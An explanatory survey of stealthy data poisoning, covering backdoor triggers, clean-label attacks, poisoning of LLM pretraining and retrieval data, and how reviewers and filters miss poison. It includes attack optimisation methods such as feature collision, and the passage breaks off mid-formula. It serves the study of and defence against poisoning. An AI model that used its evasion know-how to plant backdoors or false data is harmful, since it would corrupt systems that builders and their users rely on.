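# Stealthy Data Poisoning: How Hidden Triggers in Training and Retrieval Data Pass Review, and How They Can Be Found

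## Poisoned data, triggers and how data is reviewed

Data poisoning means adding or altering data so that an AI system that learns from the data, or looks things up in it, behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because the people who build such systems rarely write the data themselves. A language model learns from millions of web pages, an image classifier from photographs that strangers took and tagged, and a spam filter from whatever arrives in the inbox. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they fetch documents when someone asks a question and base the answer on them. Outsiders can often write to the collection these documents come from as well.

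Attackers poison data for different purposes. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, from targeted poisoning, which makes it wrong about a few particular, unmodified inputs. Attackers can also plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a pattern, phrase or feature). Otherwise the model works normally, so ordinary use gives its owner no hint that anything is wrong.

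### A yellow square on a stop sign

Suppose a firm is training a classifier to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. An attacker slips in some photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them, each with the label "speed limit". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the total error over all the examples as small as possible:

total error = Σ L(F(x), true label) over clean images + Σ L(F(x with square), "speed limit") over poisoned images

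Here F(x) is the model's answer for image x and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Reducing one sum barely interferes with reducing the other, because no clean photograph contains the square. The model can make the first sum small by classifying the signs correctly, and the second by letting the square override all other features. This only requires enough spare capacity to learn both rules, which large networks easily have.

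The yellow square is the trigger. If 100 of the firm's 10,000 training images are doctored, the poison count is 100 and the poison rate is 1%. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. If the model classifies 184 out of 200 marked stop signs as speed limits, the attack success rate is 92%.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tested a backdoor attack on a set of 8,612 US traffic-sign images. Their backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Pictures of a flower and a bomb also worked as triggers, but the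 bomb version lost almost three points of accuracy on unmarked signs, which a careful customer might notice.

An attack's success rate needs a baseline, because a sticker on a sign slightly lowers accuracy even in a classifier without a backdoor. In a variant of the attack that counted any wrong label as a success, adding the square to the signs lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy dropped to 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of the errors, though the square alone caused some.

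Anyone who opens one of the doctored photographs can see a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this because every altered example still carries the label a person would give it. Our attacker could, for instance, put the yellow square only on genuine speed-limit signs. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, since the model can predict the label from the sign itself and is less likely to learn to rely on the square. The US standards agency NIST (2025) instead defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker has no control over the labels. The two definitions mostly cover the same attacks, but an attacker who could write false labels and chooses not to meets only the first.

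*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker needs almost no knowledge of the target model to use a hand-picked trigger such as a yellow square. More refined attacks compute the alteration, which requires a model to compute it against. An attacker without access to the real model collects similar data, trains a stand-in (a surrogate model), tunes the poison on it and hopes the effect carries over. According to the longer survey by Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect have worked this way.

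### How builders gather data, and where they check it

Web pages reach a language model's training set by a fairly standard route. A crawler copies the pages, a tool extracts the plain text by removing menus and boilerplate, and filters discard most of that text. Anyone who can write on a crawled page can add to the raw material, even if they don't own a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections under other people's articles as one way to do this.

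The first check is the choice of sources. Builders decide which crawls and archives to use and keep blocklists of addresses they don't want. For code, they also select by licence. These choices are based on where a text came from, so a stranger's comment on a respectable news site benefits from the site's reputation.

The automatic filters come next. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues reconstructed has rules on document length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words. A language classifier keeps only pages it rates as English with a probability above 0.65, and a second classifier scores writing quality against a threshold that varies by topic. Deduplication removes near-identical documents, which reduces the number of copies left by crude mass pasting.

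These filters measure form and don't check whether a document is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested this on code from a data-poisoning service that protesters run. About two thirds of the samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet a public curation pipeline kept nearly as large a share of the samples as of real source code. This is more a limit of the filters' purpose than a fault in them, since their designers wanted to remove spam, gibberish and page boilerplate.

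People can read a sample. Whether that helps depends almost entirely on the size of the dataset. If a share r of the items is poisoned and a reviewer reads m items at random, the chance of meeting at least one poisoned item is

1 − (1 − r)^m

For the traffic signs, with r at 1%, a reviewer who looks at 300 images has about a 95% chance of seeing a doctored one. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned, a team that reads 10,000 of them has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognise it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, call thorough inspection of every sample impractical at this scale, which seems right.

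The last check comes after training, when the builder tests the finished model on a validation set of held-out examples. In Gu and colleagues' setting, the customer accepts the model if its accuracy on this set reaches a target. The test is good at catching indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy by design, but it misses a backdoor because the validation images don't contain the trigger, such as a yellow square.

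Documents in a retrieval collection reach the model by a shorter path than training data and usually go through fewer checks. Software cuts each document into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The system then finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question and gives them to the language model. The main control is over who may add documents or which websites the system may search. Even if the builder tested the model thoroughly beforehand, a new document can affect answers the same day, without a training run or new tests.

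### What an outsider can and cannot do

The attacker who matters here has no inside access. Graf and colleagues describe, for web text, an attacker who can use the web as any visitor or site owner does, but cannot see or alter the training code, machines, dataset or weights, and doesn't know which pages the crawler will take. Some builders publish their filtering tools, so the attacker can run those too. The attacker plants some items and hopes that a few of them end up in the final dataset.

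By this standard, the BadNets attacker was an insider. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer pays a dishonest company to train the model, so the attacker controls the entire run and can freely write false labels. In some tests on handwritten digits, the researchers had to change the training settings before the poisoned model would learn properly, which someone posting pictures on the internet could not do. The digit tests also used high poison rates, from around 10% of the training data upwards. BadNets is therefore good evidence about what a network can learn from poisoned data, but rather weak evidence about what an outsider can make it learn.

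NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because someone has to put the trigger into the input after training. In the stop sign example, the attacker has to put a sticker on the sign. With a language model, the attacker may have to do much less after training, because users can supply the trigger themselves. Graf and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the model to produce nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that people asking about those topics get no useful answer.

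Recorded cases tend to be cruder. Both overviews by Cinà's group cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn from its conversations and picked up offensive statements from users. They also cite a group of extremists who skewed Google's image search by submitting falsely labeled pictures.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks produce similar symptoms, and news coverage often runs them together.

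| Attack | What the attacker changes | The model's weights | Example with road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning | Some of the examples the model learns from | Come out different after training | Doctored photographs enter the training set |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents the system looks things up in | Stay the same | A false page on road signs enters the collection that a driving assistant searches |
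| Prompt injection | Instructions placed in an input | Stay the same | Text in the input tells an assistant to report a speed limit |
| Adversarial example | One input to a finished model | Stay the same | A sticker, computed to fool an honest classifier, goes on a stop sign |
| Weight tampering | The weights themselves | Change directly | Someone with access to the model file edits it |

Adversarial examples and backdoors are the easiest to confuse, as both can use a sticker on a stop sign. An adversarial example targets a model that has not been tampered with, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the pattern first and training makes the model respond to it, so the pattern can be unremarkable.

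The abstract of BadNets reports that the backdoor survived when a user retrained the network on Swedish signs, and that the trigger then cut accuracy by 25% on average. To get a drop that large, Gu and colleagues directly multiplied the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the trigger. Without that step, accuracy on the Swedish signs was 74.9% when they were clean and 61.6% when they carried the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points, or about half as large.

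Retrieval poisoning resembles adversarial examples and prompt injection in some ways and training poisoning in others. It does not change the model's weights, it acts only when the model is used, and its effect stops if the owner deletes the planted document. But as in training poisoning, the attacker plants the document in advance in a store that many people share, without knowing who will ask what, and depends on an automatic selection step to pick it up. Some planted passages contain instructions to the model, which makes the attack also what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, while others just state something false.

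### From spam filters to web-scale training

The idea is older than deep learning. Around 2004 many spam filters worked by estimating, for each word t, how strongly it pointed to spam:

P(spam | t) = P(t | spam) P(spam) / [P(t | spam) P(spam) + P(t | legitimate) P(legitimate)]

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and "meeting" appears in 20% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam. The formula then gives a message containing "meeting" a 9% chance of being spam, so the filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. If spammers start putting "meeting" into 30% of their messages, and users train their filters on that spam, the figure rises to 60% and the filters begin to block real invitations. Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested this attack with common English words in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). The share of flagged messages that were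 spam fell from 85% to 67% in one configuration and from 94% to 84% in another. They doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory, because the biggest spammers would all have to cooperate. Their experiment came two years before the 2006 paper that Zhao and colleagues credit with introducing poisoning attacks.

Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) describes an evasion attack, though it is often classed as poisoning. They added common words to spam to get it past a filter that had already finished learning, and this worked on one of the two filters they tried. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming reviewed these early results and concluded that the threat was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

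That verdict looked less safe by 2008, when *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) showed that 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, could make the popular SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and every attack message was correctly labeled as spam in training. This makes the attack clean-label poisoning by the definition above, and its attacker was much closer to a real outsider than the one in BadNets nine years later. The attack was not subtle, though, because the messages contained whole dictionaries. At 2% of the messages, one version held more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so a poison rate can look tiny or huge depending on whether you count messages or words.

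BadNets brought the subject to deep networks in 2017, but it dealt with dishonest contractors. Poisoning by a stranger on the internet seemed hard to do at scale, because researchers generally assumed that poison had to make up a fixed percentage of the data, and 1% of 100 million documents is a million documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) undercut that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly the same. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both give the number as 250. The largest training set was more than forty times the size of the smallest, so the percentage of poison needed fell by about the same factor. However, this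 number counts only documents that are in the training set, and an outsider has to get them through the crawl and the filters first.

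## What it means for poisoned data to be stealthy

Poisoned data is stealthy if it looks ordinary to whoever or whatever checks it, so the term has a definite meaning only relative to a particular reviewer. A photograph with a slight colour tint can fool someone who has never seen the original, but not someone who compares the two side by side. A false sentence about a drug can pass every spelling and repetition filter and still stand out to a pharmacist.

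### Four kinds of reviewer

Any reviewer has to tell two distributions apart: what clean items look like and what poisoned items look like. Suppose the reviewer gives each item x a suspicion score s(x) and flags it if the score is above a threshold t. Then

true-positive rate = P(s(x) > t | x is poisoned)

false-positive rate = P(s(x) > t | x is clean)

Lowering the threshold for flagging an example raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. A reviewer who flags everything catches all the poison but also flags all the clean data, so the gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone. Poison is perfectly stealthy against a reviewer if the rates are equal at every threshold, because a flagged example is then no more likely to be poisoned than any other.

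The gap also has an upper limit. Suppose 30% of clean documents and 50% of poisoned ones contain a typing error, and the two groups don't otherwise differ. Then no reviewer, human or machine, can get a gap of more than 20 percentage points from a single document. Statisticians call this limit the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned documents.

The score is either a person's impression that something is off or a number that an automatic filter computes, such as the share of repeated lines. Both the person and the filter check one item at a time, so neither can detect that a harmless-looking document is one of hundreds of related documents.

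A statistical test over the whole dataset can detect poisoning even when each poisoned document looks unremarkable. If a phrase normally occurs in 1 of every 10,000 documents, a collection of a million should contain about 100 documents with the phrase, with a standard deviation of about 10. An attacker who adds 50 more raises the count to 150, five standard deviations above normal. If the phrase were ten times as common, the same 50 documents would raise the count by only about 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily happen by chance. The test also requires a reliable estimate of the phrase's normal frequency, which the tester may not have.

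An auditor of a trained model has to decide whether it is poisoned. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), 15 participants with a computer science background, split into three groups, analysed image classifiers and decided which were poisoned. The group with one particular analysis tool reconstructed much more effective triggers than the others, so an audit's result depends a lot on the auditor's tools. Audits can catch poison that looked fine when each item was checked separately, but only after the builder has paid for the training run.

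### Five properties that are easy to confuse

An altered item is imperceptible if a person can't tell it from the original, even when comparing them side by side. It is natural-looking if a person without the original finds nothing odd about it. A perceptible change can still look natural. In *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), reviewers noticed an Instagram-style colour filter in 98.6% of cases when they had the original for comparison, but in only 33% to 39% when they didn't.

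An item is correctly labeled if it has the label a person would give it. It is statistically ordinary if, in whatever features a test measures, it fits the normal pattern of the dataset both alone and together with the other poisoned items.

The fifth property belongs to the trained model, which should show no visible change in its normal behaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the ideal case as

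G(x) = F(x) if x does not contain the trigger, and G(x) = R if it does

where F is a clean model, G is the backdoored one and R is the output the attacker wants. Real backdoors only approximate this. The BadNets traffic-sign network, for example, lost 0.7 points of accuracy on unmarked signs.

| Case | Imperceptible | Natural-looking | Correctly labeled | Statistically ordinary | No visible effect on normal behaviour |
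|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible mark on a stop sign labeled "speed limit" | Yes | The image is | No | No, if a test compares the label with those of similar images | Usually |
| Fluent false claim in an article | No original to compare | Yes | No label to check | One copy is, hundreds may not be | No, people who ask about the subject may get the false answer |
| Sunglasses as the trigger in face photographs | No | Yes | Up to the attacker | Each photograph is, but the link between sunglasses and one name may not be | Only partly, since ordinary people wear sunglasses |
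| Rare string of symbols in a document | No | No | Up to the attacker | No | Yes, since almost nobody types the string by accident |

Even when the trigger is invisible, an inspector can easily spot a label that contradicts the picture, as Li and colleagues point out. In the extreme case, which Zhao and colleagues call a label modification attack, the attacker changes only the label, so the image is identical to the original but the item is still obviously wrong.

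In 2020, Li and colleagues thought nobody had yet perfectly combined hidden triggers with clean labels. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that 20 participants, despite being warned, did no better than guessing at picking out poisoned data with both features.

A fluent falsehood gets past a reviewer who checks its form but doesn't know the facts. This is roughly what happened with the protesters' code samples, which a public curation pipeline kept nearly as often as real source code.

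Which trigger is stealthier, sunglasses or the rare string, depends on whether the check comes before or after training. A reviewer has no reason to object to a face in sunglasses, but once the model is in use, customers who happen to wear them will set off the backdoor and may complain. The string looks strange on the page, although web crawls are full of serial numbers and broken code that look just as strange. After training, ordinary users see no sign of it.

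### What the error rates mean in a large collection

A filter that catches 90% of poisoned items and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones sounds strong. Suppose a builder runs it over 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned:

poisoned documents flagged = 0.90 × 250 = 225

poisoned documents missed = 250 − 225 = 25

clean documents flagged = 0.01 × 99,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about 1 in 4,400 of the flagged documents is poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million.

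How much this matters depends on what the builder does with flagged documents. Deleting them all removes 1% of the clean data, a small loss for someone whose filters already discard most of the web. That still leaves 25 poisoned documents, and an attacker who expects the filter could plant 2,500 to get 250 through. But nobody can delete 1% of the genuine files in a hospital's patient records or a law firm's document collection, so someone has to read the flagged ones.

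Random checks are inefficient at this scale. The team with a 2.5% chance of encountering a poisoned document among 10,000 randomly chosen ones would have to read about 1.2 million to raise that chance to 95%. If it instead reads 10,000 documents drawn at random from the flagged pile, the chance rises to about 89%, because poisoned documents are 90 times as concentrated there. A filter can therefore be very good at selecting documents for people to read even when it is far too inaccurate to establish that a particular document is poisoned.

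### How researchers test what people notice

Researchers have often claimed, without testing this, that people wouldn't notice their poisoned data. Liu and colleagues found that papers on attacks against image classifiers rarely measured stealth, and *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* makes the same criticism of work on text backdoors.

Liu and colleagues re-created 20 published attacks on six image datasets and showed the results to computer science students at three institutions. The students returned 1,526 questionnaires containing 30,369 judgements. Half of the attacks were adversarial examples and half were backdoors, so the averages below don't describe poisoning alone.

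| What the reviewer could see | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect image next to its original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| The suspect image and three clean images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| Only the suspect image | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Liu and colleagues had expected reviewers without reference images to do worst. These reviewers caught more altered images than those with three references, so the researchers rejected the claim that attacks are likely to escape novices. That conclusion seems too strong, because the reviewers without references also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. The gap between the rates at which they flagged altered and clean images was smaller, so they were more suspicious but not better at telling the two apart.

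Detection rates varied widely between attacks. Reviewers caught backdoors that use a visible patch about 90% of the time. With three references, they flagged only 17.8% of images from a backdoor that slightly warps the picture, not far above the 12.5% for clean images. False alarms also varied by dataset. Reviewers without references flagged 48.8% of clean images in a dataset of digits over busy coloured backgrounds, while the figure for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, stayed below 5.5%.

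In tests like these, where people answer yes or no for each image, a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because guessing has no fixed score. Other tests use a forced choice. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students saw five texts at a time, one of them with a trigger, and picked the one that seemed least natural, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For one backdoor, 33 of the 34 students chose correctly, but for others the group scored below 20%.

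With only 34 people, guessing alone will usually produce a score between about 7% and 33%. A result in that range could mean that nobody can detect the poison or that a few people can. Many of these studies are hard to interpret because they have so few participants. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), which tested triggers for networks that process short pulses like those of nerve cells, had 25 participants and reports detection rates from 4% (one person) to 84%, depending on the trigger.

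Forced choice can also reveal effects that people aren't aware of. The Decoder's *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* describes an experiment in which DeepMind researchers altered pictures so that an AI model misread, for example, a vase as a cat. People still saw only a vase, but when asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, they tended to choose the one the model misread as a cat. Someone who reports seeing no difference may therefore still do better than chance when made to choose.

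Participants also have to be attentive. Liu and colleagues first tried paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, as a check, included pairs of identical images and pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half the pairs in each group different. An attacker who tested poison on these workers without such a check could have concluded that replacing a picture entirely was hard to notice.

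Even a careful test differs from real review, and some of the differences make poison easier to catch while others make it harder. Test participants know there is poison to find, and it is common. It was in one text in five in the forced-choice test and about nine pairs in ten in the side-by-side test, but only one in 400,000 documents in the collection of 100 million. People who look through thousands of clean items probably become less alert. If reviewers with the error rates from the three-reference test read 10,000 random items from that collection, they would have about a 1.5% chance of catching any poison and would flag about 1,250 clean items.

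The students in that test worked quickly, however, with a median time of 66 seconds for 20 images, or 3.3 seconds per image. A professional might look longer or zoom in. But even at the students' pace, one pass through 100 million images would take about 46 years of full-time work, so closer inspection is only practical for a small sample.

Expertise is harder to study because experts are expensive. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) had software engineers with at least four years of Python experience look for poisoned code. It recorded their detection rate, false-positive rate and finishing time, which are sensible measures, but it tested only three engineers.

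### Silent Branding: the same images for people and a model

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang et al., 2025) hides logos in an image generator's training pictures, so that the generator later adds the logo to pictures when nobody asked for it. The main version has no trigger, so it is data poisoning but not a backdoor. Jang and colleagues gave people and an LLM judge (a language model that reviews data) the same images to assess under the same criteria.

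The researchers used two datasets, one of varied high-quality images made with the image generator Midjourney and one of tarot cards in a single artistic style. Software blended a logo into the scenery of each picture. For comparison, the researchers also pasted logos of similar size at random positions. Participants reviewed 25 originals and 25 poisoned images with the same logo. They decided whether each image was suitable for training and could also mark it as manipulated. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same task.

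People easily spotted the pasted logos. With the blended logos, they rejected between 0.52% and 1.50% of the images, whether poisoned or original, across the two datasets. GPT-4o's rejection rate was 6.2%, which Jang and colleagues describe as close to the rate at which it wrongly rejected originals. Neither people nor GPT-4o could tell blended images from clean ones well, and GPT-4o mainly rejected more images of both kinds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

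The logos were visible. People and GPT-4o both found a logo in the poisoned generator's pictures when they were shown it and asked whether it appeared there. The reviewers of the training images had looked at the same logo 25 times, but they didn't know what to look for, and a small emblem on a mug or a wall is normal in a picture. In terms of the five properties, the poison was natural-looking but not imperceptible.

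It was also statistically unusual, because the same logo kept turning up. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could pick out the repeated pattern when they gave it several images at once and asked about the set, and that it then consistently found the logo in later images. They left an efficient version of this check to future work because long inputs with many images take a lot of compute. The result suggests that detection can depend as much on what a reviewer is asked as on how well the reviewer sees.

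The poison had little effect on the generator's normal performance. A score for how well its pictures matched their descriptions went from 0.314 to 0.313, and a score for the tarot style went from 0.880 to 0.872. But the attack needed a lot of poison:

| Share of training images with the logo | Generated pictures with the logo, Midjourney data | Generated pictures with the logo, tarot data |
|---|---|---|
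| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An outsider is unlikely to control a quarter of a large web dataset, but someone who publishes a small themed collection controls all of it. In a variant where a common phrase or one type of object triggered the logo, poisoning 5% of the images put it in 45.5% and 48.5% of the relevant pictures. The logos could also spread to a second generator trained on pictures from a poisoned one. The share of pictures with the logo fell only from 51% to 43% in the best of four trials for the attacker, and from 18% to 7% in the worst.

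### Where the usual measures depart from human judgement

Human tests are slow, so researchers often calculate a number instead. The simplest measures compare an altered image with its original pixel by pixel. The mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (altered pixel − original pixel)²

and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale where higher means more similar. Neither takes into account where the changes are. In a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, making every pixel 8 steps brighter gives an MSE of 64. Turning a single black pixel white gives 63.5. The numbers are nearly the same, but one change is a faint brightening and the other is a white dot on a dark background.

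Perceptual similarity scores are designed to match human vision more closely. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from them. These scores can work well. In *Sneaky Spikes*, SSIM was consistent with the participants' judgments about which triggers were hard to see.

Liu and colleagues calculated 24 such measures and compared each one's ranking of the attacks with how often people caught them. When people saw the original beside the altered image, the rank correlation (where 1 means the same order) was 0.79 for MSE and 0.78 for LPIPS. When they saw only the altered image, the correlations fell to 0.42 for MSE and 0.59 for LPIPS. The drop makes sense because all the measures use the original, which the reviewers no longer had.

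MSE can be a poor guide to whether reviewers will notice a trigger. The Instagram-style filter had the highest MSE of any attack in the study, at 4,225, compared with 333 for a small BadNets patch. Yet reviewers without the original image caught the filter little more than a third of the time, and caught patches in general about 90% of the time. People are more used to filtered photographs than to black-and-white squares in the corner of a picture.

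In Silent Branding, too, the images that people accepted had only slightly better PSNR values than the ones they easily caught. The accepted images, in which the logos were blended, had values of 24.8 and 21.2, while those with pasted logos had values of 20.6 and 18.7. The values for the blended images were within the range of 17.4 to 25.2 that Liu and colleagues measured for patch attacks.

For text, the usual measure is perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a passage. If the model gives the words w₁ to wₙ the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each in light of the words before it, then

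perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If a model gives every word in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage has a perplexity of 20. A random string whose symbols each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000, so a filter can easily separate the two. But perplexity only measures how predictable text is, so a fluent false statement scores low. Harmless text can also score high, including poems, part numbers and writing in a dialect that was rare in the model's training data.

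Averaging perplexity over a whole document can also hide a few improbable symbols. If a document has 990 words with a probability of 1 in 20 and 10 symbols with a probability of 1 in 10,000, its perplexity is about 21, compared with 20 for the clean text. A person would probably notice the ten symbols immediately. A filter is much more likely to catch them if it scores short stretches of text separately, but it then has many more chances to raise a false alarm on each document.

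## How image perturbations are kept below what people notice

A perturbation is a change to an existing picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and an attacker can alter all of them at once. Each change is too faint for a person to notice, but their effects add up in the model.

### How faint changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results:

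score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

Suppose it answers "speed limit" if the score is above zero and "stop" if it is below. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker shifts each pixel value by 0.03, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the score in the same direction:

change in score = 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92

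The attacker changed each pixel value by about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This raised a stop sign's score from −0.5 to 0.42, and the classifier now calls it a speed-limit sign.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half the shifts raise it and half lower it, so ordinary camera grain rarely fools a classifier. The typical change is 0.01 × 0.03 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than when every shift pushes the score the same way.

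Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument about models that were already trained. Their linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. That shift was easy to see, but a shift of 0.007 was enough to change the answer for one picture given to GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs. They also tried to protect a network by training it on randomly shifted pixels, but it still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong, about the same as the 89% for an unprotected network.

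### How far the sum carries over to deep networks

A deep network can behave much like a weighted sum when its input changes only slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. For a small change, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel (the gradient) acts as that pixel's weight.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the sum of 0.92 means little without the score it is added to. It flips a score of −0.5 but not one of −10, and in a larger picture the original score can grow along with the change. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as strong as before. They also showed that a linear classifier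 need not be vulnerable to changes people can't see. They trained one on pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white. It learned to ignore the noise, so changing its answer required turning the right half grey, which anyone can see.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the arithmetic in another way, by accounting for the size of the weights. Designers usually give a layer with n inputs starting weights of a typical size proportional to 1/√n, so the combined effect of n small shifts grows with √n instead of n. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so by this account a network that classifies it is about 7 times as vulnerable. They proved the √n rule for most common network designs before training. In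 their experiments it also held after training, but it weakened when they penalised steep responses strongly enough. The linear part of a network's response accounted for most of the damage, so the simple sum is a decent guide for small changes.

Nobody has settled why training leaves networks with such exploitable slopes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that the cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A perturbation can then slightly activate many overlapping features that together set off an unrelated one. In toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more overlap made the network easier to attack, and training it to resist attacks reduced the overlap. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether such training reduces overlap,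 and only indirectly. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

All of this concerns trained models, but poisoning also requires that a model can learn from changes people can't see. A 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which Gorton and Lewis list among the facts a theory has to explain, suggests that it can. The researchers perturbed pictures towards a wrong class, labeled them with that class and trained a new model on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the model then classified clean pictures correctly, so it must have learned something useful about the classes from the perturbations.

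### The attacker's problem has two levels

Researchers usually keep perturbations faint by setting a numerical limit. A norm-bounded perturbation δ is one whose size, by some fixed measure, can't exceed a limit ε. The most common measure is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Perturbations are typically limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255. This limit is only a rough substitute for human vision. Tanay and Griffin note that when a perturbation is measured by its largest pixel change, changing one corner pixel by ε counts as much as changing the entire picture by ε. The measure also doesn't account for the background, though the same noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel.

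Within the limit, the attacker has to choose changes so that the model somebody else later trains on them misbehaves. Cinà and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. For a backdoor:

choose δ to minimise L(clean test images, true labels; θ*) + L(test images with the trigger, attacker's label; θ*)

where θ* = the weights that minimise the training error on the clean data plus the poisoned data

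The lower line is the builder's training run, which the attacker can't control but can influence through δ. The upper line is the attacker's goal, a trained model that answers normally on clean images and gives the chosen wrong answer on images with the trigger. L is again the penalty for a wrong answer. If the attacker also can't change labels, this becomes clean-label poisoning.

Every new choice of δ gives a different θ*, and finding θ* takes a full training run. Suppose the attacker wants to alter 100 small pictures, which means choosing 307,200 numbers. Changing each number slightly, one at a time, and retraining for ten minutes after each change would take almost six years. The attacker can use calculus instead of trial and error, but must then trace how each pixel affects every step of training. Cinà and colleagues consider the early methods of this kind too computationally demanding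 for deep networks.

Attackers therefore use approximations. One method the survey describes, MetaPoison, borrows techniques from research on tuning training settings, and computes the poison against several networks at once so that it depends less on any one of them. Another, by Geiping and colleagues, chooses changes so that training on the poison moves the weights in the same direction as training on the attacker's goal would. A third drops the lower problem by assuming that most of the network won't change during training.

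### Feature collision

That assumption is often reasonable, because many builders download a network already trained on millions of photographs and train only its last layer on their own pictures. The earlier layers, which stay fixed, turn each picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer uses these features to draw a boundary between the classes.

Shafahi and colleagues exploited this in *Poison Frogs* (2018). Their attack, which Cinà and colleagues call feature collision, needs two pictures. The base b is a genuine photograph of, say, a speed-limit sign, and the target t is a particular stop sign that the attacker wants the model to misread. The attacker then looks for a poisoned picture p that minimises

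‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β ‖p − b‖²

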